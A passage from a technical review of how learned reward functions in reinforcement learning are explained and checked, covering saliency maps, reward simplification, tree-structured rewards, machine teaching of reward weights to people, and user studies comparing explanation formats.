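The first two outputs fit the guess, but the third does not, because the rule would have given 0. The network's output apparently keeps falling as more blocks come into view. The handmade inputs therefore confirmed the fault and corrected the researchers' explanation of it, which more maps would probably not have done.

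This second step answers a common objection to saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents. They found that the explanations are often subjective and impossible to falsify, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Handmade inputs make a claim falsifiable, but they take time to construct and only test ideas the researcher has already had. Wehner and colleagues later generated counterfactuals automatically.

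A real fault may also do no harm. When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners at once, the network's outputs changed to about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward. The researchers describe an environment with an object that removes every goal block, where the fault would be disastrous, but they did not test it.

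The Atari results show the same difficulty in numbers. The occlusion maps highlighted the ball in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the score display in the submarine game Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, so the network could detect the reward from the change in digits. Breakout updates the score one step later. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They then trained policies in each version of each game. The last column below gives the return from the learned reward divided by the return from the true one.

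| Game | Score display | True reward | Learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The maps alone would lead a reader to expect the Seaquest reward to fail without the display and the Breakout reward to be fine. Instead, the Seaquest reward did better relative to the true reward without the display. There is only one figure per case, so the rise may be chance, but there is no sign of the expected collapse. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, although rescaling every reward is harmless and a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter the policy completely. They also warn that their methods could create a "false sense of security",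 because a clean map doesn't guarantee a sound reward.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave tackle the irrelevant differences directly, by removing as many as possible before anyone looks at the reward. Their preprocessing has four steps:

1. Decide which rewards count as equivalent. They allow potential-based shaping but not rescaling, since their plots can handle any scale.
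2. Choose a cost that is low for rewards that are easy to read.
3. Search for the potential Φ that gives the equivalent reward r′ with the lowest cost.
4. Plot r′ in place of the original reward r.

The search adjusts Φ by gradient descent and only needs to be able to compute r for a given input, so r can be any kind of function. Jenner and Gleave use two costs:

sparsity cost = E[|r′(step t)|]

smoothness cost = E[|r′(step t) − r′(step t + 1)|]

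The sparsity cost is low if most steps give little or no reward, so the reader can concentrate on the few that matter. The smoothness cost is low if the reward changes gradually, so the reader can follow a trend. They also tried versions with log(1 + |x|) in place of |x|. Because a reward can be readable for other reasons, they suggest running the search with several costs and letting the user choose among the results.

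Their first tests used a 10 × 10 gridworld. They started from simple rewards, such as 1 point at a goal square in the corner, and disguised them with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. In every case the method recovered something close to the original. Each heat map shows every possible step, with a circle for staying in a square and a triangle for leaving it in each direction. The explanation therefore covers the whole reward function, which has at most 500 values.

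Learned rewards were harder to make understandable. For a reward learned from synthetic preference comparisons, preprocessing made the goal somewhat easier to see, but Jenner and Gleave say that neither the original nor the preprocessed version was easy to understand. A reward learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

Jenner and Gleave also used mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The task has infinitely many possible steps, so they plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving. Their method made the plots simpler, but they stayed noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably accurately reflects errors in the learned reward, because the method had recovered clean rewards from shaped versions of the true one. This is reasonable,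 but in the most complex of the three shaped versions, the method simplified the reward without recovering it exactly. Some of the noise could therefore come from the method's search for a simpler reward.

The search computes a cost, but the paper doesn't report its value before and after preprocessing. The finding that preprocessed rewards are "often significantly easier to understand" is based on the authors' own visual comparison of the plots.

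The result also depends on which steps the search uses to measure the sparsity cost. The new reward is equivalent to the old one for every input, but it is simple only on the steps the search averaged over. In the gridworld, these were all possible steps, weighted equally. In mountain car, they came from the same distribution as the plots. If the set of steps is too restricted, the reader can learn nothing from the simplified reward. Suppose the search used only the delivery robot's six-minute dry route, with the intended reward, and set Φ at each point to the total reward still to come. Φ is then 4 at the start, 5 after one minute, and 9 one minute before the door. Each of the first five minutes now earns −1 + 1 = 0, and the last earns 10 − 1 − 9 = 0. The sparsity cost over this route is zero, the lowest possible value, and the plot is blank, even though the reward is still equivalent to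 the original. Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car plots did not go blank, but a search over a single policy's trajectories could produce this result if the potential is flexible enough.

### Imitating a reward network with a tree

In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Russell and Santos approximated the reward with a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds a number. To imitate a network, a program collects inputs, records the network's output for each, and chooses the questions that best separate high outputs from low ones.

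According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos ranked features across all states by Gini importance and for a particular state with LIME. Gini importance adds up how much the decision tree's splits on a feature help to separate the outputs. Russell and Santos argued that if the two rankings correlated well, people could trust these features as an explanation of the reward.

But agreement between the two rankings does not establish fidelity to the network, because a tree and a set of local explanations can both overlook the same fault. The descriptions by Michaud and colleagues and by Jenner and Gleave give no fidelity figure for the tree and do not identify the data behind it, so they provide no grounds for treating it as an accurate copy. Michaud and colleagues object to the approach itself because the network may have faults that the simpler model does not capture, and Jenner and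 Gleave object because a fitted model will usually not be equivalent to the original reward.

Measuring fidelity is not difficult. *Cracking the Black Box* (2020) describes trees that imitate a network for valuing actions in sport, although this network predicts success and is not a reward function. The researchers compared the trees' outputs with the network's on a test set, and for their recommended method the correlations were almost always above 0.9 and often above 0.99. Results for policies have been less encouraging. *CDT* (2020) argues that imitation trees are unsuitable for interpreting the original agent, partly because converting a tree with gradual decisions into one with yes-or-no decisions usually made its predictions much less accurate.

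A perfect fidelity score applies only to the kind of data used to compute it. Suppose all of the delivery robot's recorded trips were dry and took either four or six minutes. A tree with the single question "Did the trip take at least five minutes?" that gives 4 for yes and 6 for no matches the learned reward exactly on these trips. For a 15-minute trip, the tree still gives 4, but the learned reward gives 10 − 15 = −5. Testing the tree on more four-minute and six-minute trips would not reveal this error.

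### Rewards learned as trees

If the reward function is itself a tree, people can read it directly instead of relying on a copy that may be inaccurate. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such a tree from preference comparisons. Each question in the tree compares one number in the state or action with a threshold, and each leaf holds the reward per time step for its region. The program adds questions that improve the fit to the preferences, then removes those that add too little accuracy for the extra complexity. A tree can also express the hot-coffee penalty from the delivery example, which no single weight could.

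Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons (about an hour of human time) per task. When a program supplied preferences based on the true reward, the resulting policies did as well as those trained on that reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people compared the same trajectories, learning succeeded in two tasks and failed in the other two.

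They examine in detail one failure from a driving task called RoboCar, in which the car sometimes reached the goal and at other times made no attempt to. The first tests in the eight-leaf reward tree were sensible, giving the highest reward for being close to the goal, but others penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most successful trajectories in the data came from episodes in which the goal was straight ahead, so the tree had learned to reward driving straight.

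Multiplying the time spent in each leaf by its reward shows how much reward the bad behaviour received. In one late episode, the car spent 104 of 200 steps beside the goal and received about 63 points. In another, it spent all 200 steps driving away from a goal behind it and still received about 51. Both episodes were in the top 10% by learned reward, so someone looking only at total scores would probably not have suspected a problem.

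The successful example that the paper describes in detail is a maze with food in one corner. The tree placed its highest reward where both coordinates exceeded about 8, which almost exactly matches the true food region. Bewley and Lecue state that they picked this run at random from five repeats, which makes it better evidence than the best of the five. However, they still chose which task and which source of feedback to present.

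Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, extend the idea to images. Each question in their tree gives a probability of going left or right instead of a definite answer, so that a program can train the whole tree by gradient descent. The reward is then

R(x) = Σ P(leaf | x) × reward(leaf),

an average over all leaves. The alternative is to use only the most probable leaf. This "hard" version can be traced through a few decisions, while the "soft" average cannot.

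Kalra and Brown's clearest example is CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They collected trajectories from a random policy, under which the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the permitted range, and a program labelled the preferences. The tree learned from these preferences had three questions and four leaves. Heat maps over all cart positions and pole angles showed that the tree rewarded small angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

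When the cart started near the centre, policies trained on this reward scored 190.9 with the soft version and 200 with the hard one, out of a possible 200. When it started close to the limit, they scored 8.8 and 7.7, while policies trained on the true reward scored 172.0. Kalra and Brown call this a silent misalignment, because the reward is wrong but behaviour in the usual environment doesn't reveal it. This is stronger evidence than a picture alone, since testing from starting positions outside the training range confirmed the fault that the tree exposed. It doesn't show whether readers would notice the fault, however. The RoboCar fault appeared in the tree as a strange question, but here a question was missing, so a reader has to remember that the cart's position should matter.

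Trees also get harder to read as tasks become more complex. For images of the digits 0 to 3, where the digit is the reward, a tree with three questions had interpretable heat maps, and policies trained on it achieved about 98% of the best possible return. For the digits 0 to 9, the tree had 15 questions, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out exactly how the tree sorted the images. Even a complete explanation can fail to help people predict rewards if they can't follow it.

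For Atari games, they sorted frames by how likely a question in the tree was to send them left, and showed only the two extremes. Most frames lie between these, so the explanation no longer covers every input, but the extremes were still informative. In Breakout, the tree rewarded frames where bricks were already gone, not the moment when the ball hits one. In the shooting game Beam Rider, it gave no reward to frames with the yellow flash that marks a destroyed enemy, apparently because a similar flash appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a conventional network's reward did the same, but that network offered no comparable warning before the agents were trained.

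The more readable tree-based policies also scored lower than the network. By the interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results, the best tree-based policies scored 29.3 in Breakout and 94.9 in Beam Rider, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for the network. Both of these tree-based scores came from the soft version, while the best hard versions scored 16.6 in Breakout and 64.1 in Beam Rider.

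### From single cases to rates

These examples show that the methods can find real faults, including some that training a policy in the usual environment would not reveal, but they don't show how often the methods succeed. Michaud and colleagues discuss three reward networks in detail, two of which relied on the wrong information. Even if these three were a random sample of learned rewards, the 95% confidence interval for the share with such a fault would run from about 9% to 99%. The method's success rate would still be unknown, because nobody knows how many faults the maps missed.

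The researchers also knew the true reward, an advantage that the owner of a learned reward lacks. The gridworld maps surprised Michaud and colleagues because they could compare the maps with the environment's code, and Kalra and Brown knew that their CartPole data contained few useful examples of the cart leaving its range. A fairer test would mix faulty and sound rewards, show the explanations to people who don't know which is which, and count both the faults they catch and the sound rewards they reject. The Seaquest result suggests that some of the faults they catch would have little effect on behaviour.

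Few researchers were testing explanations with people when most of this work appeared. A 2022 survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues selected 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning from 92 candidates and found user studies in only 12 (24%). Most work in the field explains policies, so this figure is not an estimate for reward explanations. Milani and colleagues add that some of the studies asked whether people believed an explanation was useful without checking that it was. A paper may also have used participants for something other than testing its explanations. The 62 people in Bewley and Lecue's experiment compared trajectories, described their own expertise and ranked the tasks by difficulty, none of which shows whether they could have read the tree.

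## User studies in which people infer a reward from behaviour

Researchers can test whether people understand a reward by showing them an agent's behaviour and then asking what the agent will do in a situation they have not seen. Most researchers who have run such studies suppose that the viewer assumes the agent is pursuing a high reward and works out which rewards would make its choices sensible. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles swapped, where the machine gives the demonstrations and the person infers the reward. A program can simulate such a viewer, try different demonstrations on it, and pick the ones that teach it the most.

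In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) prefer to show people behaviour even when the reward weights are available as numbers, partly because features such as aggressiveness in driving can be hard to define.

The studies that follow this approach use rewards that researchers wrote by hand as weighted sums. The results therefore show how well people can infer such a reward from behaviour, but not whether they would notice a fault in a reward learned from human data.

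### Demonstrations that rule out weights

The simplest simulated viewer reasons perfectly. If the agent takes route A when it could have taken route B, this viewer discards all weights under which B would have scored higher. Let w be the list of weights and μ the list of feature totals that a route collects, with later steps discounted. The weights that survive are those with

w · (μ_A − μ_B) ≥ 0.

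Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out one side. For example, the clip in which the delivery robot chose a four-minute wet route over a six-minute dry one ruled out any wet-floor penalty above 2 points.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these inequalities to find a small set of demonstrations. No set can single out the true weights, because many rewards make the same policy optimal. The target is therefore the whole region of weights under which the agent's policy is optimal. Their method has four steps:

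1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature totals that follow from each action in each state.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the target region, and drop the redundant ones.
3. Generate a demonstration from every possible starting state and note which inequalities it establishes.
4. Keep adding the demonstration that establishes the most missing inequalities, until none is missing.

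Finding the smallest such set is a case of the set-cover problem, a standard problem in computer science.

In Brown and Niekum's worked example, a grid has two rows of three cells. The top-left cell ends the task, the cell beside it is grey, and all the others are white. An agent that starts in the top-right corner goes around the grey cell. Let w be the weight of a white cell, g the weight of the grey one, and 0.9 the discount factor. The two routes earn

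direct: w + 0.9g + 0.81w

detour: w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.6561w.

The target region is the set of weights satisfying g ≤ 2.539w, which makes the detour at least as good, and w ≤ 0, which gives the agent an incentive to finish. A single demonstration from the top-right corner establishes both inequalities. The example's other demonstration starts elsewhere and shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two colours could still have equal weights.

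Even the better demonstration fits many reward functions. If the penalty for a white cell is 1 point, the penalty for the grey cell could be 3 points or 300. The agent would behave the same way in the six-cell grid with either penalty, but in a larger grid where the detour takes ten extra steps, it would cross the grey cell if the penalty were 3 points and go around it if the penalty were 300. The demonstrations cover only the environments whose inequalities were used in step 2.

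Brown and Niekum compared their set-cover method with an earlier one by Cakmak and Lopes, which adds demonstrations as long as they shrink the volume of reward weights that remain possible. All the learners in these experiments were programs. On 20 random grids with eight features, the most thorough version of the earlier method chose an average of 8.45 state-action pairs, and a program that studied them picked a wrong action in 18.6% of states. The set-cover method chose an average of 17.16 pairs, and the error rate fell to 0.7%. The earlier method can stop too soon when two actions are equally good. If the demonstrations include both, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the method stops even though some features may never have come up.

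### What the viewer has to know already

These methods make strong assumptions. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* points out that the teacher must know the true reward and how the learner learns. Someone explaining a learned reward function can compute its output for any input, but can only guess how people learn. The viewer must also know every feature the reward depends on.

Two features are enough to show why. Suppose that every trip by the delivery robot ends in a delivery, a minute costs a points, and a wet crossing costs b points. The viewer sees two demonstrations:

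- The robot takes a four-minute wet route and not a dry one of four and a half minutes. Therefore 4a + b ≤ 4.5a, so b is at most 0.5a.
- The robot takes a four-minute dry route and not a wet one of four and a half minutes. Therefore 4a ≤ 4.5a + b, so b is at least −0.5a.

If the robot always chooses between a dry route and a route with one wet crossing, and their lengths differ by more than half a minute, all the remaining weights predict the same trips, so the two demonstrations are enough to predict which route it will take.

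Adding the hot-coffee penalty, which takes off 4 points for each wet crossing with coffee on board, doesn't change the inequalities, because neither demonstration involved coffee. With a = 1 and b = 0, a robot carrying coffee loses 8 points on a four-minute wet route and 6 on a six-minute dry one, so it takes the dry route. A viewer who doesn't know about the penalty is certain that it will take the wet one.

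Showing the coffee trip would not help this viewer much, because it implies that b is at least 2a. That contradicts the earlier limit of 0.5a, so no pair of weights fits all three demonstrations. A viewer who knows about coffee and gives it a penalty c would instead infer that b + c ≥ 2a, so c must be at least 1.5a.

Mathematically, a weighted sum is not a restrictive form for a reward, because each feature can be any function of the state, as Brown and Niekum argue. But a person can only infer the weight of a feature they have thought of. Sanneman and Shah note that the design of the driving experiment by Huang and colleagues assumes that the viewer knows the correct features. Lee and colleagues told their participants the features. None of these experiments tested people who had an incomplete list of features.

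### Viewers who reason inexactly

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tested whether it helps to simulate a less perfect viewer. Their simulated viewer begins with a range of possible weights w and updates their probabilities after each example:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

For an exact viewer, P(example | w) is 1 if the example is optimal under w and 0 otherwise. People may not be able to tell an optimal trajectory from a slightly worse one. The approximate versions therefore use a distance d between the trajectory shown and the one that would be best under w. A viewer with a cutoff rules out w only if d exceeds a threshold τ. A gradual viewer never rules out any weights completely, but makes them less likely in proportion to exp(−λd). Huang and colleagues tried three distances:

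- The reward distance is the number of points, according to w, by which the trajectory shown falls short of the best one.
- The Euclidean distance is the average physical distance between the two trajectories over time.
- The strategy distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same broad strategy, such as merging behind another car, and infinite if they don't.

The choice of distance can change what a viewer learns. Suppose the delivery robot takes a four-minute wet route instead of a dry one of four and a half minutes, and a viewer considers the belief that the robot loses 1 point per minute and 0.6 per wet crossing. Under this belief, the robot would lose 4.6 points on the wet route and 4.5 on the dry one, so an exact viewer rejects the belief. A viewer who uses the reward distance with a threshold of 0.2 keeps it, because the routes differ by only 0.1 points. A viewer who compares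 positions may still reject it, because the routes run through different corridors.

The gradual viewer with the reward distance uses the same formula as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The cutoff and gradual versions are identical for the strategy distance, which leaves five approximate viewers. For each viewer, a program repeatedly added the example that most increased the probability of the true weights, stopping at ten examples or when no further example helped.

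Huang and colleagues assumed that people can learn from examples but need several. They therefore chose the values of τ and λ that made the program show the largest number of different examples while still teaching the simulated viewer something. They did not fit these values to human data.

### The driving experiment

The examples came from 21,216 simulated situations on a three-lane motorway with one self-driving car and one other car. The reward had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change of speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Huang and colleagues weighted these features so that the self-driving car would not be overly cautious about keeping its distance.

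In most situations the other car doesn't affect the best route. The informative situations fall into three classes, each with two possible strategies. When merging, the car can go ahead of the other car or behind it. When stuck behind a slow car, it can follow or overtake. When another car is close behind, it can change lanes or speed up.

For the exact viewer, the program picked only one example, because the best trajectory in that situation differs at least slightly for every candidate reward. A viewer who perceives and reasons perfectly can therefore identify the reward from that example alone. In simulation, an exact viewer also learned the weights from a random sequence, while the approximate viewers learned little from it.

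The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could afterwards name the car's two possible goals. After watching the examples, participants saw six test situations, one for each strategy in the three informative classes. They picked the car's trajectory from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Ratings counted as positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. The test therefore gave equal weight to all six strategies, including rare ones, but left out the uninformative situations that make up most of the driving.

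Participants did best with examples chosen for a viewer with a cutoff and the Euclidean distance. Examples chosen for most of the other approximate viewers led to scores not much better than those for the exact viewer, even though participants saw more examples. The number of examples was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = 0.03).

Huang and colleagues then compared the best approximate viewer with a random baseline of eight situations. They chose the sequence with median informativeness from 1,000 random sequences. The difference was not significant.

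People did well on strategies they had seen. Those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge in front, but never behind, tended to expect it to merge in front every time. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a count of helpful examples, which was negative for people who had seen only the opposite strategy.

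Huang and colleagues say a sequence has "coverage" if it includes at least one example of each strategy. They added this requirement to both the random sequence and the best approximate one, and tested the new sequences on 53 more people.

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best approximate viewer against exact viewer | 0.025 |
| Best approximate viewer against random examples | 0.23 |
| Random examples with coverage against random examples | 0.159 |
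| Best approximate viewer with coverage against random examples | 0.049 |

The combination of coverage and an approximate viewer did best, but the evidence is thin. Huang and colleagues used the same participants' answers to pick the best of five viewers and to compare it with the exact one, which biases the comparison in favour of the one they picked. They acknowledge that the result in the last row is not corrected for multiple comparisons. For coverage overall, they report a marginal effect (F = 1.82, p = 0.07). An F of 1.82 would give a p-value of about 0.18 here, but a t of 1.82 would match the reported p-value.

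The strong correlation makes the harm from one-sided examples harder to dismiss. This harm also contradicts the results from simulated viewers, for whom an extra optimal example only narrows down the weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first predict a strategy and then a trajectory within it, or may copy behaviour without inferring a reward.

Brown and Niekum wrote a learning program that assumes its teacher picks informative demonstrations, so it also learns from what the teacher left out. It learned a ball-sorting task more efficiently than a standard program. People might make the same assumption and conclude that if the car ever merged behind, someone would have shown it. This inference would be sound for a well-chosen teaching set but wrong for a random sequence, so it could matter whether people know how the explainer chose the examples.

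### Teaching weights to people

Lee, Admoni and Simmons adapted the set-cover method for human learners in a series of studies. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they added techniques that human teachers use, such as starting with simple material. People performed better when the demonstrations were chosen to be visually simple and to make patterns easier to find. In their next paper, they report that their first method of gradually making demonstrations more informative had not significantly improved learning.

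The 2022 study by Lee and colleagues changed the alternatives that the simulated viewer considers. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstration with routes that deviate by one action and then continue optimally. Few people would think of such routes. For example, a robot that avoids a patch of mud and later drives through it may not be following any sensible reward. The new method samples reward weights that the viewer might believe and uses the routes they would lead to as the alternatives. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining weights.

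In one example, a delivery robot loses 3 points for mud and 1 point per action. In the first demonstration, it takes two extra actions to avoid mud, so the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two actions. The viewer may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. A second demonstration corrects this by showing the robot drive through mud to avoid a four-action detour, so the penalty for mud can be no larger than the penalty for four actions.

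The researchers tested the method on 216 people recruited online and removed four outliers. Each participant learned the rewards of three simple games, in which abstract shapes hid what the objects meant. Participants knew each game's three features and had to infer the weights from five or seven demonstrations. The four groups of 54 covered every combination of old or new alternatives with features introduced all together or a few at a time.

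Participants then had to draw the agent's best route in six new environments per game, two each of low, medium and high difficulty. A test was difficult if few of the sets of weights a viewer might plausibly infer led to the right route. Difficult tests could therefore separate people with a precise idea of the weights from those who knew only which features were good or bad.

Across all groups, 86% of routes were optimal on the easy tests, 71% on the medium ones and 40% on the hard ones. The demonstrations in all four conditions left equally large regions of possible weights, so in theory they gave the same amount of information. Even so, people did better on hard tests with the new alternatives (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%). The methods did not differ significantly overall, so a different mix of test questions could have favoured either one.

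The loss on easy tests came from only one of the two groups that saw the new alternatives. People who learned about the features a few at a time scored 91%, while those who saw all the features at once scored 75%. The two groups with the old alternatives scored 88% and 91%. Introducing the features gradually therefore seems to have prevented the loss, although it had no significant effect across the whole study. The group with both new techniques also had the highest average on the hard tests, at 45%, but rated the task as more mentally demanding than the other groups did.

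### Checking understanding along the way

A fixed set of demonstrations can go wrong if the viewer misses an early point, so Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the teaching in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program keeps a set of guesses about what the viewer believes the weights are. Each demonstration or wrong answer makes the guesses that conflict with it less likely but doesn't rule them out at once, so the program can cope with a viewer who forgets or misunderstands something.

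The researchers excluded two of the study's 206 participants, leaving 68 in each of three groups. All of them knew the reward features and learned the weights for the delivery game and the harder skateboard game. The "open" group saw only demonstrations. The "partial" group also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they made a mistake. The "full" group did the same, but after a mistake they also saw another demonstration and took more tests until they got one right. In each group, the median total of demonstrations and tests was 11 for delivery and 22 for skateboard.

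Afterwards, everyone predicted the agent's route in six unseen environments per game, again with two at each level of difficulty. Regret was the reward of the best route minus that of the participant's route. It averaged 0.42 in the open group, 0.29 in the partial group and 0.24 in the full group. The 43% drop from open to full was significant, but the partial group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard game, where regret was 0.62 in the open group and 0.33 in the full group.

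Part of this improvement may come from practice, because the partial and full groups had already drawn routes during the lessons, while the open group first drew them in the final test. Practice would also explain why the partial group came close to the full group. Adding a group that practised drawing routes without learning whether they were right would help separate the effect of practice from that of feedback.

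The difference in regret did not show up in people's own ratings, so a study that only asked people whether an explanation helped them would have missed it. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the agent's strategy, or in how much they thought each demonstration or test had helped. In the skateboard game, the partial group rated its teaching as less usable than the open group rated its own, and some members of the partial group asked for more demonstrations.

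This approach works best for one person at a time. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) extends it to groups whose members know different things. It combines their knowledge into a single model of the team.

In all of Lee and colleagues' studies, a program chose the demonstrations from the same game as the tests, with the same features and weights but different layouts. The tests measure whether people can apply the weights to new layouts, including difficult ones, but not how people respond when a new environment contains something that none of the demonstrations could have shown, such as a new kind of terrain.

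### Test positions outside the demonstrated range

The four-room experiment by Frost and colleagues is a partial exception to the claim that researchers do not test coverage, although it tested explanations of a policy rather than a reward. One group saw wide-ranging clips of the agent, and one of the two tasks took place in a room that the agent visited only in those clips.

To produce the wide-ranging clips, Frost and colleagues run the agent and pause it at a random moment. A second policy then steers it to a new position, and the agent takes over again for the part that people watch. They steer the agent because placing it directly in a random position, though simpler, could put it somewhere it could never reach. If they know nothing about where the agent will start in use, they aim for an even spread over the reachable positions.

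In the experiment, a handwritten program steered the agent and achieved this even spread. In a more complex world, researchers would have to train a steering policy, and the clips would leave out any places it failed to reach. Frost and colleagues expect the method to help when the agent starts from new positions or when small local changes lead it to them, but not if the physics of the whole environment changes.

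The wide-ranging clips led to better results in only one of the two tasks. In the other, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail. Each of the two agents used could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a person who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups did.

In the task where the clips did help, picking the agent's next moves, the other two groups scored far below chance. This was partly because one of the wrong options showed a policy that always succeeded, while the agent usually failed in the test room.

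A viewer who reasons like the simulated ones would infer from the clips that the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal. They would then work out the best route from the new room and pick the successful option, which is the wrong answer even though they inferred the right reward. Huang et al. and Lee et al. avoided this problem by using agents that always act optimally. With an imperfect agent, some of the lowest scores may come from people who understood the reward.

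## User studies that compare formats of reward explanation

An explanation of a reward function can show the agent's behaviour, the function's weights, a shorter list that merges those weights into broader concepts, or a forecast of the points behind each choice. To compare these formats, researchers give them to different groups of people and ask everyone the same questions. The results depend heavily on the questions, because people do well when a test asks for the information that their explanation displayed.

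### Reward decomposition

Many agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action. This is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. One number per action shows which action the agent prefers but not why. Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward. The designer first divides the reward into types c, such as deliveries, minutes and wet crossings, whose sum is the full reward. The agent learns a separate value for each type, and since expected returns add up,

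Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c.

People see the values Q_c as a set of bars for each action. Under the delivery robot's intended reward, the bars at the fork are 10, −6 and 0 for the dry route and 10, −4 and −4 for the wet route.

The length of a bar depends on both the reward's weight and how often the agent expects to collect that type of reward, so a bar of zero can mean either that the weight is zero or that the agent never expects to collect the reward. The dry route has a wet-floor bar of zero under both the intended and the learned reward, so only the bars for the wet route distinguish the two. An explanation that shows bars only for the action the agent chose can therefore hide the penalties that the agent avoids.

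Decomposition also requires someone to name the reward types before training. An ordinary reward network fitted to human comparisons outputs a single number that isn't divided into types. Both decomposition studies described next used rewards that researchers had written by hand.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on people with no background in AI. They built a simple real-time strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of the four quadrants of a map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

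The reward had six types, including damage to enemy forts and the destruction of friendly ones. The researchers also made saliency maps for each bar. They changed one property of the objects at a time, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and coloured the map more brightly where the change had a larger effect on the bar.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. A control group saw only the game and the score, and the other three groups also saw the bars, the maps or both. Everyone went through the same 14 decisions, chosen to include every kind of object and some similar situations. At each decision, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent makes decisions.

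The researchers scored these descriptions with a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions and deductions for details. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain. These results don't show that the combination is better than bars alone, because that would require comparing those two groups directly. The half of participants who had seen bars, with or without maps, scored higher than the other half (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

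The groups also differed in what they wrote. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars. Only eight people noticed that the agent was what the researchers called "paranoid" about harming its allies, and all eight had seen bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. The evidence for two other differences is much weaker. Nine of the 13 people who wrote that the agent considers future rewards had seen bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed its odd behaviour near death had seen maps. Each split, or a more uneven one in the expected direction, would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Anderson and colleagues also chose these four observations from 18 because they looked interesting.

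The paranoia suggests that the bars describe the agent's forecasts rather than the reward function itself. The trained agent never seemed to attack an ally when it had another option, yet its bars often showed heavy predicted losses from doing so. The researchers traced this to SARSA, the learning algorithm, which estimates values for the policy the agent follows during training, including random exploratory moves, some of which hit allies. The delivery robot could show the same effect. If it accidentally crossed a wet floor on one in ten trips along the dry route during training, the intended reward would give that route a wet-floor bar of −0.4, although the trained robot stays dry. The forecast would be at fault, but an owner who reads the bars as a description of the reward could end up changing a reward function that was fine.

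The explanations improved participants' predictions less than their descriptions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. In two situations where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing (25%). In one of these, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. In three other situations, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to combine everything they had seen. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

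Participants predicted each decision before seeing the explanation for it, so a correct answer required them to apply what they had learned earlier. The test therefore measured transfer, but only to 14 situations that researchers chose from one agent's games. A different selection, with more easy decisions or more surprising ones, could have changed the ranking of the groups.

### Choosing which decisions to show

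Bars explain one decision at a time, so someone has to choose the decisions. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, chooses those where the agent has most at stake. It defines the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

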